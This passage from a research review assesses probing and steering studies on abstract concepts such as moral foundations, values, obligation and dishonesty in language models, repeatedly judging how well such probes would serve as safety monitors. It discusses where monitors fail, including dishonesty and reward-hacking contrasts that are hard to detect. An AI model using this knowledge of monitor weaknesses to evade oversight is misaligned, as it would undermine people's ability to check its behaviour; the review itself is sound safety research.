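Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025), in *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, use "abstract concepts" in yet another sense, for relations such as "previous" and "next". They gave Llama 3.1 models prompts with several examples of a relation, such as words paired with their opposites, and a new item to complete. They built a vector for each prompt from the outputs of three attention heads, the components that move information between tokens.

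The vectors for opposites and for categories (as in table and furniture) stayed much the same when the prompt changed, with an average similarity of 0.8 across languages and 0.7 between open questions and multiple choice. Opiełka and colleagues found no stable vector for "previous" or "next". Prompts for these two concepts grouped by familiar lists, such as the alphabet or the days of the week, or by whether they contained words or letters.

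The tasks for "next" have less in common than their shared name suggests, so this result is weaker evidence of a failure of abstraction than it looks. In one task, the model must say what follows Monday, which requires knowing a familiar order. In another, it sees a row of letters, dots and an asterisk and must give the letter after the asterisk, which requires attention to positions in the prompt. A model could do both well without treating them as one concept.

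| Work | What counts as abstract | What it is compared with |
|---|---|---|
| *Causal Probing for Internal Visual Representations in Multimodal Large Language Models* | Meanings with no direct visual counterpart, such as justice and danger | Objects, visual styles and emotions |
| Fan and colleagues | Properties of a whole response, such as its persona or topic | Formatting, such as emojis and bold type |
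| Lindsey | Nouns for things that aren't physical objects, such as duty and time | Concrete nouns, people, countries and verbs |
| Opiełka and colleagues | Relations of order, such as previous and next | Opposites, categories and translation |

The same concept can count as abstract in one of these studies but not in another. Emotions are abstract by concreteness ratings, but the image experiment put them in a separate category. If it had included them in its abstract category, giving the two groups equal weight, that category's average success rate would have been 50% instead of 25%, not far below the 59% for entities. Elephants are concrete, but Fan and colleagues would class "mentions elephants" as a high-level property, like "mentions machine learning". The relation between a word and its opposite can't be seen or touched, so Opiełka and colleagues were comparing some abstract concepts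 with others.

Dishonesty fits more than one of these senses. It can be a property of a whole response, which Fan and colleagues found easier to steer. It is also a relation between what a speaker says and what the speaker believes, and Opiełka and colleagues had trouble finding a stable vector for relations.

### Why a readable concept may be hard to steer

Suppose an activation has only two numbers, and the later layers use only the first to predict the next word. If the second number encodes a concept, a probe can read the concept perfectly, but adding to that number doesn't change the output.

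Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, found something close to this in real models. Billa used the logit lens, which applies a model's output step to activations from an earlier layer. That step normally turns the final activation into scores for the next word. If the correct word scores highest, the information is already in a form the output step can use. Billa compared this with first passing the activation through a small neural network trained to transform it.

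In Gemma-2-2B, the network recovered the next item in sequences such as the days of the week 91% of the time at layer 5, while the logit lens recovered none up to layer 15. Steering at layer 13, halfway through the model, had almost no effect, but steering at layer 24 worked. For capital cities and their countries, the network recovered every answer at its best layer, while the logit lens recovered 28%.

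Billa distinguishes three situations. If even the network can't recover the concept, there is nothing to steer. If the network can recover it but the logit lens can't, the information is present, but difference-in-means steering tends to fail. If the logit lens can recover it too, steering works. Across 24 sets of two-answer questions, the logit lens's best accuracy closely predicted the effect of steering, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. Steering worked well for continents and hardly at all for whether numbers are odd or even.

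A linear probe may work even when the logit lens scores poorly, because the logit lens can use only the directions that the model's output step uses, while a probe can learn others. Failed steering is therefore weak evidence against a monitor. Similarly, Sadeghi and Becker found that the best direction for detecting truthfulness, a concept closer to the ones monitors need, was a poor one for steering.

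Billa's work also shows that differences between question sets can distort comparisons between concepts. The original sets covered arithmetic, capitals, sequences, opposites and analogies, and they differed in format and number of possible answers. Across these sets, the logit lens barely predicted steering, with a correlation of 0.18 that could easily be chance. The strong relationship appeared only after Billa gave every set two possible answers, balanced groups and consistent wording. The image experiment used different images and questions for each of its four kinds of concept, so its ranking could also reflect those differences. Billa tested only single-token answers, whereas a property such as honesty shapes a whole response.

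The best place to read a concept may also differ from the best place to change it. Opiełka and colleagues ranked attention heads by how consistently they represented a relation and by how much they affected the answer. Many heads that ranked high for consistency ranked low for effect. Vectors from the consistent heads sometimes identified the right relation even when the model answered wrongly. These vectors could steer the model, but they worked best at ten times their normal size and needed a prompt that already contained examples of the relation.

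Steering can also change how a model describes something without changing what it does. In a separate test, the team that ran the image experiment built a vector for auxiliary lines, the extra lines people draw to solve geometry problems. Adding it made words such as "parallel" and "perpendicular" more likely, but not "connect" or "extend", and the models solved hardly any more problems. In the same way, a vector for honesty might make a model talk about honesty without making it more honest.

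## Probes for moral foundations, personal values and obligation

Researchers have trained probes for loyalty, equality, courage, envy and many other values. The probes usually do well on text that resembles their training examples, and some do much worse on other text. None of the studies set out to compare values with concrete concepts such as dogs or hammers, so they can't show whether the probes do worse because values are abstract.

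### Two ways of dividing up values

Moral Foundations Theory, which Hopp and colleagues tested with brain scans, pairs each virtue with its violation, such as care with harm or loyalty with betrayal. It groups care, fairness and liberty as "individualizing" foundations, which protect individuals, and loyalty, authority and sanctity as "binding" foundations, which hold communities together. Some versions leave out liberty. If a model organised morality this way, the directions for foundations in the same group should lie closer together than those for foundations in different groups.

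Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values is about what people want from life more than what they condemn. It lists ten broad goals: achievement, benevolence, conformity, hedonism, power, security, self-direction, stimulation, tradition and universalism. Schwartz arranges them in a circle, with compatible values, such as benevolence and universalism, close together and values that tend to conflict, such as benevolence and achievement, on opposite sides. Some are not value concepts, since a person can value excitement without judging anyone.

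### What matched sentences give away

Abdelwahab and colleagues trained a probe for ambition on matched sentence pairs. It was 91% accurate at layer 15 of Llama-3-8B and 92% accurate at layer 32, the last layer. Probes for investigation, democracy and envy gave similar results. When they scrambled the training labels or the input text, accuracy fell to about 50%, so the probes rely on information in the activations.

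The probes may be detecting largely vocabulary, since the two sentences in a pair use different words. Abdelwahab and colleagues also averaged the vectors that the model looks up for each token before its first layer, which contain no information about word order or context. A probe on that average was 87% accurate for ambition, and reading the last token at layer 15 instead added only four percentage points. The model's processing mattered more in longer stories, where a probe could still detect the two ambitious sentences from the last token but not from a running average.

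GPT-4o wrote and labelled all the sentences, including those in the test set, so the probes may do worse on text from other writers.

Abdelwahab and colleagues made their smaller probes with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of activations varies most. With 40 of these directions, the ambition probe was 78% accurate at layer 15 and 84% at layer 32. With 80 directions, it was 80% accurate at layer 15 and 88% at layer 32. They call this good accuracy, and it is far above guessing. For a monitor, however, the drop from 91% to 80% at layer 15 is large. If scores are normally distributed, a probe with 91% accuracy catches about 64% of cases at a 1% false-positive rate, while one with 80% accuracy catches only 26%.

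The test can't measure how many directions a concept uses, partly because the 80 directions come from ordinary book sentences and so are the main ways ordinary prose varies. A concept with a single direction of its own would fail if ordinary prose varied little along that direction, while a concept spread over dozens of common directions would pass. The result does show that much of the signal for ambition lies in directions that must also encode other concepts, which could make a probe specific to ambition harder to build.

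Accuracy was higher still in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026), which trained a probe for each of the six moral foundations on small open models from the research institute Ai2. Each probe learned from 32 pairs of sentences, one moral and one neutral, and was tested on eight more pairs. In the 1-billion-parameter model OLMo-2 1B, every probe reached 100% at some layer. All six were at least 94% accurate even at the first layer, which again suggests that individual words give the probes much of the information they need. But a perfect score on the 16 test sentences is compatible with a true accuracy as low as 79%.

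### Do moral concepts share a direction?

A general detector for moral content works best if the foundations share a direction, but a detector for loyalty alone needs them to differ. Reblitz-Richardson measured the overlap by comparing the weights of the six probes. The cosines between probes would be close to 1 if the model had only one direction for "this is a moral matter", and close to 0 if the foundations were unrelated. At layer 7 they averaged 0.26, ranging from 0.19 for care and authority to 0.33 for loyalty and authority. For six non-moral concepts (sentiment, formality, grammaticality, tense, number and topic), the average was only 0.013.

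The moral probes clearly have something in common, but Reblitz-Richardson notes that it may be emotional charge rather than morality, and that ruling this out would take a set of emotional but non-moral sentences. The comparison concepts are also a problem, because concepts like tense and topic have no obvious relation to each other, while care and fairness belong to one family. Six emotions or six kinds of animal would make a better comparison, and they might have just as much in common as the moral concepts do.

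The cosine between two probes also depends partly on which neutral sentences the researcher chose as negative examples. When Reblitz-Richardson contrasted the six non-moral concepts with one shared set of neutral sentences, instead of a matched set for each, the average cosine between the concepts' probes rose from 0.013 to 0.53.

Reblitz-Richardson also found that the six moral directions span five dimensions. Five is the maximum because the calculation first subtracts the average direction, and six random directions would also span five. The result therefore rules out only a single moral direction with minor variations.

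If the 0.26 is accurate and noise is equal in every direction, a probe along the average of the six directions would keep about 62% of the separation. If each foundation's own probe had a d′ of 3, the general probe would have a d′ of about 1.9. At a 1% false-positive rate, it would catch about a third of cases, compared with about three-quarters for the foundation-specific probes.

All of these cosines come from probes with 2,048 weights and only 64 training sentences. Many different sets of weights can separate so few sentences perfectly, so a probe can be accurate even if its direction is partly arbitrary. To test how much the directions depend on the choice of pairs, Reblitz-Richardson redrew the 32 pairs at random 200 times, allowing repeats, and retrained the probes each time. From layer 6 onwards, the new directions had an average cosine above 0.8 with the originals, with one slight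 exception. But a redrawn set contains nearly two-thirds of the original pairs, which guarantees some agreement.

Reblitz-Richardson computed a second set of directions in the larger OLMo-2 7B from 30 published vignettes, five for each foundation. These agreed only weakly with the original directions, with cosines for the same foundation from 0.07 (authority) to 0.21 (liberty). Different foundations within the original dataset had a higher average cosine, about 0.41, when computed with the same method. At these sample sizes, a direction therefore depends more on the dataset than on the foundation. Reblitz-Richardson still counts the result as support for the original directions because all six cosines are positive. Five vignettes give a very noisy estimate, so the true agreement is probably higher. Noise also pulls cosines between foundations towards zero, so the foundations may overlap by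 more than 0.26.

### When the kind of text changes

Many moral situations involve more than one foundation. Reblitz-Richardson had a Claude model write 300 dilemmas, 20 for each of the 15 pairs of foundations. In one, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following protocol would mean hours more agony, which sets care against authority. New probes, one for each pair, separated dilemmas from matched neutral sentences with an average accuracy of 94.2%.

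That figure is probably too high. It uses each probe's best layer out of 16, and each probe was tested on only four pairs of sentences. A probe that is right 80% of the time has a 17% chance of classifying all eight sentences correctly, and choosing the best layer raises the chance of a perfect score.

About 12% of a dilemma probe's direction (measured by squared length) lay in the plane of its two foundations, compared with 4% for a plane of two unrelated foundations. Reblitz-Richardson suggests that much of the other 88% represents the conflict itself. Much of it could also be noise, since there were only 16 training pairs for each kind of dilemma, or it could reflect the narrative style that distinguishes the dilemmas from the simpler sentences.

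A more useful test for monitoring is to run the six original probes on the dilemmas. In more than 95% of pairs, the dilemma scored higher than its neutral partner. But with the thresholds from training, the authority and loyalty probes did little better than chance. The percentage of dilemmas they flagged was less than 20 points higher than the percentage of neutral sentences they flagged. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the directions transfer and only the thresholds need adjusting. That conclusion is too optimistic for a monitor, because comparing a text with its own neutral partner cancels out differences in topic and style. In use, a monitor has no such partner and must apply one threshold to very different texts.

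In a much larger study, *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) tested moral directions on text that people wrote for their own purposes. They used seven open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, each before and after the training that turns it into an assistant. They built a difference-in-means vector for each of five foundations from about 200 one-sentence vignettes. One care vignette described a girl who points and smirks when a stranger drops a phone. The comparison vignettes described people breaking social conventions, as in Hopp and colleagues' brain study. Yu and colleagues then used the vectors to score Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation, keeping only posts with a single, confident label.

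The table shows results for the seven models before assistant training. The last column applies the formula for normally distributed scores.

| Vector | Separation (d′) | AUROC | Cases caught at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the five foundations in Qwen2.5-7B, the best model | 0.59 | 0.66 | 4% |
| Authority, the best foundation (median model) | 0.39 | 0.61 | 3% |
| Loyalty, the worst foundation (median model) | 0.25 | 0.56 | 2% |

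Flagging posts at random would catch 1%. Even these results overstate how well the vectors detect each foundation, because Yu and colleagues used the same Reddit posts to choose the best layer for each one, and considered only layers where the vector pointed the right way. In Llama-3.1-8B before assistant training, the vector pointed the wrong way at a third of layers on average, so posts about a foundation scored lower at those layers than the comparison posts. The results support only the claim that average scores shift in the expected direction, which is weaker than Yu and colleagues' description of the foundations as "highly separable linear axes".

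The low scores don't prove that the models represent loyalty or authority badly. Difference-in-means vectors can do much worse than other directions in the same activations, as Sadeghi and Becker found for truthfulness. These vectors also came from vignettes of about 13 words, each describing something a person sees. Reddit users argue, joke and change the subject, and the last token of a post may come long after the moral point. Training a probe on some of the Reddit posts and testing it on the rest would help find the cause. The problem would be transfer from the vignettes if the probe did well, and the labels or the representation if it did badly.

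Assistant training raised the separation for care by 0.35 in Llama-3.1-8B but lowered the separation for all five foundations in Qwen2.5-7B. A developer who retrains a model would therefore need to test its monitors again.

Some foundations were also hard to tell apart. In all 14 models, loyalty posts and authority posts were only 0.06 to 0.27 standard deviations apart, even at the best layer. In the assistant version of Llama-3.1-8B, the distance was 0.07, compared with 0.82 between sanctity and authority. A loyalty monitor built this way would flag posts about authority almost as often as posts about loyalty. However, the loyalty vector was the weakest of the five, so it may have transferred poorly to Reddit.

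Fairness was closer to authority than to care in 12 of the 14 models, although the theory groups it with care. Reblitz-Richardson's small models show traces of both patterns, as loyalty and authority have the highest cosine similarity of any pair at layer 7, and fairness is slightly closer to authority (0.29) than to care (0.26). Neither study found the theory's two groups, though Reblitz-Richardson's test could not have reached statistical significance with only six foundations.

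In *BACH-V*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) provide the most encouraging evidence of transfer. They trained probes for ten values, including equality, integrity, courage and rest, in six models of 3 to 9 billion parameters. The training texts discussed each value in abstract terms, and GPT-4o rated every word from 0 to 6 for how strongly it related to the value. The researchers then ran the probes on descriptions of concrete events and on the reasoning behind decisions. A typical event for curiosity would be children finding a hidden diary and spending hours deciphering it. In all six models, texts about a value scored higher on that value's probe than on the other nine.

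The probes could have learned to detect the value's name, since every sentence used to produce the relevant training texts had to contain it. This is less likely because the probes also succeeded on stories that never use the name, but some of the event texts came from Wikipedia and news articles, which may well use it.

The results are also averages over many texts, and these can differ clearly even when a probe is poor at detecting a concept in individual texts. Suppose a probe scores texts about courage half a standard deviation higher, on average, than other texts (d′ = 0.5). With 100 texts in each group, the averages would differ by about 3.5 standard errors, which is convincing evidence that the groups differ. But at a 1% false-positive rate, the probe would catch only about 3% of the courage texts.

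Zhang and colleagues say in their limitations section that any single-layer probe is limited because the signals are distributed, and that "averaging substantial amounts of diffuse signals is necessary". They did not measure how diffuse the signals are or compare them with signals for concrete concepts, so this is at most weak evidence that models represent values diffusely.

On balance, these studies suggest that how well probes for values work depends on context, more than that they work poorly in general. They can do very well on text like their training data, and the clearest failures came when the kind of text changed. The same may be true of probes for concrete concepts, which none of these studies tested.

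### Values shown with and without instructions

The probes above mostly detect values in text that a model reads. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (Han, Lim and colleagues, 2026) studies values in the model's own answers, which is closer to detecting how a model itself behaves. Han and colleagues collected about 26,000 real user questions and had models answer them with and without an instruction to prioritise one of Schwartz's values. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each answer expressed the value. For each value, the researchers computed one difference-in-means vector from the instructed answers and another from the uninstructed ones.

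The two vectors for each value partly overlapped. In Qwen2.5-7B, the parts they shared formed a rough version of Schwartz's circle when plotted in two dimensions, and those dimensions captured 72.5% of the variation among the ten values. The differences between the vectors did not form a circle. The model therefore seems to have learned how the values relate to one another, and these relationships appear whether or not anyone asks it to express a value.

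For each of ten values, Han and colleagues subtracted the uninstructed vector from the instructed one. The ten resulting vectors resembled one another, with an average cosine of 0.476, which they attribute to a general tendency to comply with instructions. If they are right, a probe built by telling a model to act out a value will partly detect compliance. It could then miss the same behavior when the model acts without being told to, which is the case that matters most for safety monitoring.

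Neurons specific to the instructed vector responded more to keywords, such as "warning" and "threat" for security, while those specific to the uninstructed vector responded more to context, such as personal projects and setbacks for achievement. An automated method produced these descriptions, so they are only suggestive, but they fit the idea that a probe trained on instructed answers will rely more on keywords and less on context.

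### Sparse features behind the foundations

Yu and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders to examine what their foundation vectors contain. At each sampled layer in four models, they took the ten features whose directions were closest to each foundation's vector. They found the web texts that activated each feature most strongly, had GPT-5.1 describe what those texts had in common, and asked people who knew the theory to check the descriptions.

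Some features divide a foundation into sensible parts. In Llama-3.1-8B, the "care" features include ones for physical suffering, large-scale atrocities and compassion. Other features have little to do with moral judgement. One "authority" feature responds to job titles such as "assistant professor", and another to polite, expert-style advice on topics such as dealing with clutter. One "fairness" feature responds to discussions of the strength of evidence from medical studies, and one "care" feature to dental health and disease prevention.

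These labels suggest that the vectors partly follow subject matter, such as institutions for authority and health for care. That would help explain their weak results on Reddit, where a post about disobeying a parent may not mention any institution. The vectors could also fire on harmless text such as a food safety manual, which is full of official requirements but may contain no conflict over authority.

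Yu and colleagues found no feature that they could confidently assign to loyalty. They attribute this to their sample of 50,000 documents, which may have contained too few relevant passages. Their vectors also detected loyalty less well than any other foundation, so its representation may be weaker. In either case, a search of sparse features provides little evidence about how many directions represent loyalty.

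### Steering values

Yu and colleagues added their vectors to the activations while the models answered a standard moral foundations questionnaire. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, the foundation's score rose or fell roughly in proportion to the amount they added.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a small push in almost any direction changes a model's output roughly in proportion to the size of the push, and Yu and colleagues chose the layer with the strongest response in the right direction. Random vectors would be a good control if their layer were chosen the same way. The effects were also small in some models. For Llama-3.1-8B, the reported slopes imply that the strongest push changed scores on a five-point scale by about 0.28 points in the assistant-trained model and 0.08 in the base model.

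Combining the ten sparse features for a foundation into one direction worked at least as well as the original vector in 17 of 20 cases. Yu and colleagues chose those features for their similarity to the vector, so some agreement is unsurprising. However, in the assistant version of Llama, the combined features changed answers about loyalty and authority, on which the original vectors had little effect.

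These directions also influence answers to a different questionnaire, which is a better sign that they carry meaning. Yu and colleagues pushed models from authority towards care, then measured their Schwartz values. Answers moved as predicted in 76% of cases, for example towards benevolence and away from tradition. Political views moved as predicted in only 4 of the 14 models.

Han and colleagues found larger effects with stronger steering. In Qwen2.5-7B, the uninstructed vectors raised scores on Schwartz's questionnaire by an average of 1.74 points on a six-point scale, and the instructed vectors raised them by 2.21. After they removed each vector's overlap with the other, the gains fell to 0.47 for the uninstructed vectors and 1.62 for the instructed ones. The instructed vectors therefore have a strong effect without this overlap, though some of it may come from making the model more compliant.

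Zhang and colleagues found that steering changed the models' judgements about whether a concrete event involved a value, as well as their choices between two actions. It did not change their judgements about whether an abstract passage concerned the value. The researchers suggest that abstract values may act as stable anchors that resist steering.

Their selection of texts offers a simpler explanation. They left out events and decisions that a model already judged with high confidence, but they kept abstract passages even though the models were nearly certain about most of them. An intervention that raises a probability from 50% to 73% would raise one of 99% only to 99.6%. The same intervention could therefore have acted on both kinds of text but had a visible effect only on the concrete ones.

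### Obligation

None of these studies trained a probe for obligation. The closest are the probes for authority, but respect for authority is not the same as duty. A parent has a duty to feed a child even if no authority demands it, and a person can defer to a boss who has no right to give the order.

Yu and colleagues compare vignettes about moral violations with vignettes about breaches of social convention. Both groups describe people breaking norms, so subtracting one average from the other removes much of what they share, including the norm-breaking. The result may help to separate cruelty from bad manners, but detecting norm violations in general would require comparing violations with acceptable behaviour.

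Models' written answers suggest that a probe for obligation could end up detecting words such as "must" instead. In *Deontological Keyword Bias*, Park, Lee and Choi (2025) asked models whether sentences were "deontic", meaning that they concern obligation. The sentences described 445 everyday situations that shouldn't involve obligation, with and without words such as "must", "should" and "ought to". GPT-4o judged 2% of the sentences deontic without such a word and 98% with one. For Llama-3.1-8B, the share rose from 0% to 54%.

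The opposite error occurred with sentences that do describe obligations. Without a word like "must", GPT-4o recognised only 6% of them, although Llama-3.1-8B recognised 98%. Park and colleagues also had people and GPT-4o rate sentences from 0 (no obligation) to 5 (clear obligation):

| Sentences | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Obligations, with a word like "must" | 4.17 | 4.95 |
| Obligations, without one | 3.11 | 0.30 |
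| Everyday situations, with a word like "must" | 3.33 | 4.90 |
| Everyday situations, without one | 1.90 | 0.10 |

GPT-4o's ratings depended almost entirely on the word. The wording also influenced people, but they rated real obligations higher than everyday situations with or without it.

Part of this may be a misunderstanding. Linguists call a sentence deontic based on the kind of "must" it contains, so a model that labels "you must bring an umbrella" deontic may be correctly answering a question about grammar. But Park and colleagues found the same tendency when they asked directly about obligation. They also found that negated forms such as "must not" have a similar effect, which is less of an error than it seems because "you must not steal" does express an obligation.

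Answers like these don't show how a model represents obligation internally. GPT-4o might represent a duty clearly and still base its answer on the word. A probe's training examples can lead it to detect words instead of duty. People often express obligations with "must" or "have to", so these words will be common in typical examples of obligation and rare in the neutral sentences. If 95% of the obligations and 5% of the other sentences contain one, a probe that detects only these words will be 95% accurate, even on new text with the same mixture.

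Such a probe would miss a broken promise that nobody describes with the word "must", and it would flag a recommendation for a good restaurant. To find out whether a probe has this problem, researchers could test it on all four combinations of word and duty:

| | With "must" | Without "must" |
|---|---|---|
| Obligation | "You must repay the loan by Friday." | "She promised to repay the loan by Friday." |
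| No obligation | "You must try the walnut cake." | "The cake has walnuts in it." |

If the four kinds of sentence are equally common, a probe that detects only the word will be right half the time. A probe that detects the duty itself should score the promise above the cake recommendation. Researchers would also need to test unstated obligations, such as a lifeguard's duty to help a struggling swimmer, because a model can neglect a duty that nobody has mentioned.

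## Surveys of many concepts at once

When a study covers only a few values, a poor result for one of them, such as loyalty, may be due to the sentences the researchers happened to pick. A survey that tests hundreds of concepts the same way is more likely to show which ones are consistently hard to detect.

### A thousand pairs of opposites

Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*, built difference-in-means vectors for 1,036 pairs of opposites that matter for AI safety, such as truthfulness and lying. They defined each pair in a sentence or two. For "genuine goal pursuit" and "reward hacking", one agent works towards the intended objective and the other exploits the reward system for credit. A language model then invented a situation and wrote two stories about it, one for each side of the pair. The two stories share their characters and premise, so subtracting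 one side's average activations from the other's should largely cancel these out.

Two models wrote the stories in five languages and ten genres, including diaries, memos and fables. Each combination of model, language and genre covered ten situations, which gave 1,000 stories per pole and about two million in total, for roughly $500. Scherbakov and colleagues ran the stories through Qwen3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, each before and after assistant training. For each story, they averaged each layer's activations over all tokens after the first 50.

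They chose named opposites because of a problem with comparing each concept to the average of many others, as Sofroniew and colleagues did with emotions. Most emotions on such a list are negative, so a vector for "calm" mostly points from bad feelings to good ones. A named opposite avoids this, but the vector then represents a contrast instead of a single concept. For example, contrasting truthfulness with lying could give a different direction from contrasting it with honest error.

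A vector needs far fewer stories to separate the poles than to settle on a stable direction:

| Stories per pole | Median AUROC on new stories | Cosine between two independent vectors |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.81–0.93 | 0.39–0.47 |
| 128 | 0.985–0.997 | 0.91–0.93 |

Simple averaging explains the last column. If each story adds random noise to the average, two vectors that each use N stories per pole should agree at about

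cosine = 1 / (1 + r/N)

Here r is the variance of the noise from a single story per pole, divided by the squared length of the true difference between the poles. A cosine of 0.39–0.47 at 8 stories implies r is between about 9 and 12.5. The formula then predicts a cosine of 0.91–0.93 at 128 stories, the same range that Scherbakov and colleagues measured.

A detector can therefore look good before anyone has found the concept's direction, as Reblitz-Richardson's moral foundation probes may have done.

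But a stable average doesn't prove that a concept has only one direction. If lying had a different direction in every genre, an average over the same mixture of genres would still stabilize. A better test is to leave out a whole language, genre or writer when building the vector, then compare it with a vector built only from the stories left out. The median cosine similarity between the two was about 0.95 for languages, 0.92 for genres and 0.87 for the two models that wrote the stories. The vectors built without those stories still separated the concepts' poles on them almost perfectly, with median AUROCs of at least 0.993.

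These directions vary a little with context, but much less than in the earlier example of four directions at right angles. If noise is equal in every direction, a cosine of 0.87 reduces a detector's separation by only 13%. This is the broadest evidence so far that a value's direction can stay similar when the context changes. But the contexts are fairly similar, because the same sentence defined the contrast for every story, and a diary entry about lying may describe much the same lie as a memo.

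### Which pairs are hard

Scherbakov and colleagues split each pair's stories into four sets and ranked the pairs by how well the four resulting vectors agreed. In all three model families, the 5% of pairs with the least agreement included truthfulness against lying, loyalty against betrayal, egoism against altruism, and goal alignment against goal misgeneralisation (pursuing the wrong goal after training). Pairs about honour and shame or classical moral dilemmas also ranked low, while those about leadership or uniformity and diversity ranked high. The rankings correlated at 0.91 to 0.96 between models, so the difficulty must lie mostly in the concepts or the stories rather than in one model's training.

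A "slow" pair needs more stories than others to reach a given level of agreement, but its direction may still become stable. Scherbakov and colleagues compared vectors from separate halves of each pair's stories, with 500 stories per pole in each half, and found a median cosine of 0.994–0.995. They kept the two stories about each situation together, which removes some of the noise.

A different set of pairs was sensitive to prompt format. The researchers presented the same stories in several formats, such as a user's message or the assistant's reply, and scored how well the resulting vectors agreed, with 1 meaning a perfect match. The pair contrasting physical violence with physical safety was among the most stable, at 0.97–0.98. The median pair scored 0.94–0.97, and a pair about working backwards from a goal scored only 0.89–0.93.

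Concreteness doesn't seem to explain which pairs are stable across formats. The most stable pairs include violence, which is easier to see than most of the survey's concepts, but also comforting against tormenting, optimism against pessimism, and formality against casualness. Verbosity against terseness is sensitive to format, even though any reader can see it on the page. Scherbakov and colleagues have a more convincing explanation: a new format changes the style of the text, and so moves the directions that represent style or ways of presenting an answer. Moral and emotional directions barely move. Pairs that were slow to settle were no more likely than others to be sensitive to format.

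### Shared vocabulary as a rival explanation

In the slow pairs, the stories for the two poles also use similar words. As a baseline, Scherbakov and colleagues tried to separate the English stories using only how often each word and two-word phrase appeared. The median pair had an AUROC of 0.986. For instance, "sorry" appears in 39 of the 200 stories about admitting an error and in none of those about hiding one. This baseline did much worse on truthfulness against lying (0.834) and egoism against altruism (0.719).

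Lying would be hard to detect this way even if every story were perfect. A liar usually tries to sound honest, so the honest and dishonest versions of a conversation may contain nearly the same words, even though only the honest one fits the facts.

Across all 1,036 pairs, the similarity of word frequencies at the two poles predicted how slowly a vector settled, with rank correlations of 0.59 to 0.65. The same measure separated the 52 slowest pairs from the 52 fastest with an AUROC of at least 0.97. Story length mattered little, and how often the stories named the concept didn't matter at all.

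A possible reason, given the formula above, is that similar words should produce similar average activations, so the difference between the poles is short compared with the noise from one story to the next. If the difference is half as long, r is four times as large, and it takes four times as many stories to reach the same cosine. For example, if r rises from 10 to 40, the cosine between two vectors built from 8 stories per pole falls from 0.44 to 0.17, but with 1,000 stories per pole it is still 0.96. If this is the whole problem, engineers can solve it by collecting more stories.

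Abstractness explains the ranking much less well than vocabulary does. Diversity and leadership are abstract, yet their pairs were among the fastest. Vocabulary's rank correlation of 0.59–0.65 accounts for only about 35–42% of the variation in the rankings. Abstractness could account for some of the rest, but that would be hard to detect in this survey because nearly all its concepts are abstract and so differ little in abstractness.

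The two explanations may also be connected, because abstractness could slow a vector down by making the vocabulary at the two poles more alike. Stories about a dog and a cat would differ in words such as "barking" and "litter tray", whereas honesty and dishonesty have few distinctive words because nobody can see the mismatch that makes a statement a lie. Researchers could test this by comparing concrete and abstract pairs with equally similar vocabulary. If the abstract pairs were still slower, shared words couldn't be the full explanation.

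Scherbakov and colleagues can't test whether abstract concepts need more examples than concrete ones with their present data, because none of their 148 classes of concepts covers physical objects. Lederman and Mahowald already have a suitable list of nouns, which they chose for their injection experiments to span a range of concreteness and frequency. It includes "hammer", "guitar", "guilt" and "goodness". Stories built around such words would show whether "guilt" needs more examples than "guitar".

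### Do the vectors represent more than words?

For the survey's median pair, a vector built from 128 stories per pole separates new stories about as well as word counts do. An AUROC near 1 on these stories is therefore weak evidence that a model represents the concept itself.

Scherbakov and colleagues tested this by masking words. For each of ten pairs, they replaced every occurrence of the 30 English words most distinctive of each pole with a vague noun such as "thing" or "place". In the stories about self-preservation, "survival" might become "place". They then rebuilt the vectors in Qwen3-8B and compared them with the originals. At layer 21, the cosine similarity was 0.94–0.98 for eight of the ten pairs, 0.91 for universalism and 0.78 for "utilitarian push". When they replaced 60 other words instead, it was 0.98 or higher.

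So most of these vectors don't depend on a few giveaway words. But the test removed only 60 words per pair, and a story about compassion contains many more clues. The test also compared only the directions, and didn't measure how well the new vectors or word counts could still separate the masked stories. The ten pairs didn't include truthfulness, loyalty or altruism against their opposites, where it matters most whether the vectors depend on such words.

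Activations at individual tokens give better evidence that the vectors represent more than words. In Qwen3-8B, Scherbakov and colleagues measured how far each token's activation lies along a concept's vector, and whether the word at that token is typical of either pole. The two correlated at 0.36 near the first layer and only 0.075 at the output. By layer 22, the activation's position along the vector correlated at 0.44 with the words before the token. From layer 7 onwards, the signal was clearest at punctuation marks, which have almost no meaning. The later layers therefore seem to accumulate information about the story so far. Some of that information could still be about vocabulary, since a running total of compassionate words would produce a similar pattern.

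### Real text and neighbouring values

Scherbakov and colleagues tested the vectors on text that wasn't written for the survey: 128,000 real chatbot conversations and 128,000 passages from the web. For each pole, they took the 128 highest-scoring texts from each collection and marked the words where the vector responded most strongly. Another language model then judged whether any marked words clearly expressed the concept. Every pair had at least one confirmed example in each of the three model families, and about 99% had 16 or more.

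The test shows that the vectors can find real examples of almost any concept in the survey, which is useful for exploring a collection of text, but it doesn't show how well they would work as monitors. Scherbakov and colleagues describe the result as reliable detection, which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports. The judge confirmed only 49–54% of the texts, even though these were the top-scoring 0.1% for each concept. It was also told which concept to look for, which may have made it more likely to confirm a match. It saw only the highest-scoring texts, so the test doesn't measure how many examples the vectors missed.

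Some of the false alarms probably come from concepts with similar vectors. In Qwen3-8B, the vector for warmth against coldness had a cosine of 0.94 with empathy against indifference and 0.85 with care against harm, while the median across all the other pairs was 0.16. A detector for harm would therefore respond strongly to a cold but harmless email. Scherbakov and colleagues found that even the closest vectors were further apart than sampling noise could explain, so the model does represent these concepts differently. But the vectors may still be too close for a detector to tell the concepts apart in a single text.

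Many of the vectors also share a general contrast between good and bad. In each model family, the direction that the vectors had most in common accounted for 23–25% of their total squared length, and pairs such as earning trust against breaking it were at one end. To check this interpretation, the researchers used Amazon reviews to build a direction that separated five-star from one-star reviews with an AUROC of 0.978. It partly aligned with the average concept vector, at a cosine of about 0.3. A probe for dishonesty could therefore respond partly to unpleasant tone, and score a complaint about a broken kettle too high.

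### Five classes of concept, and one choice that reorders them

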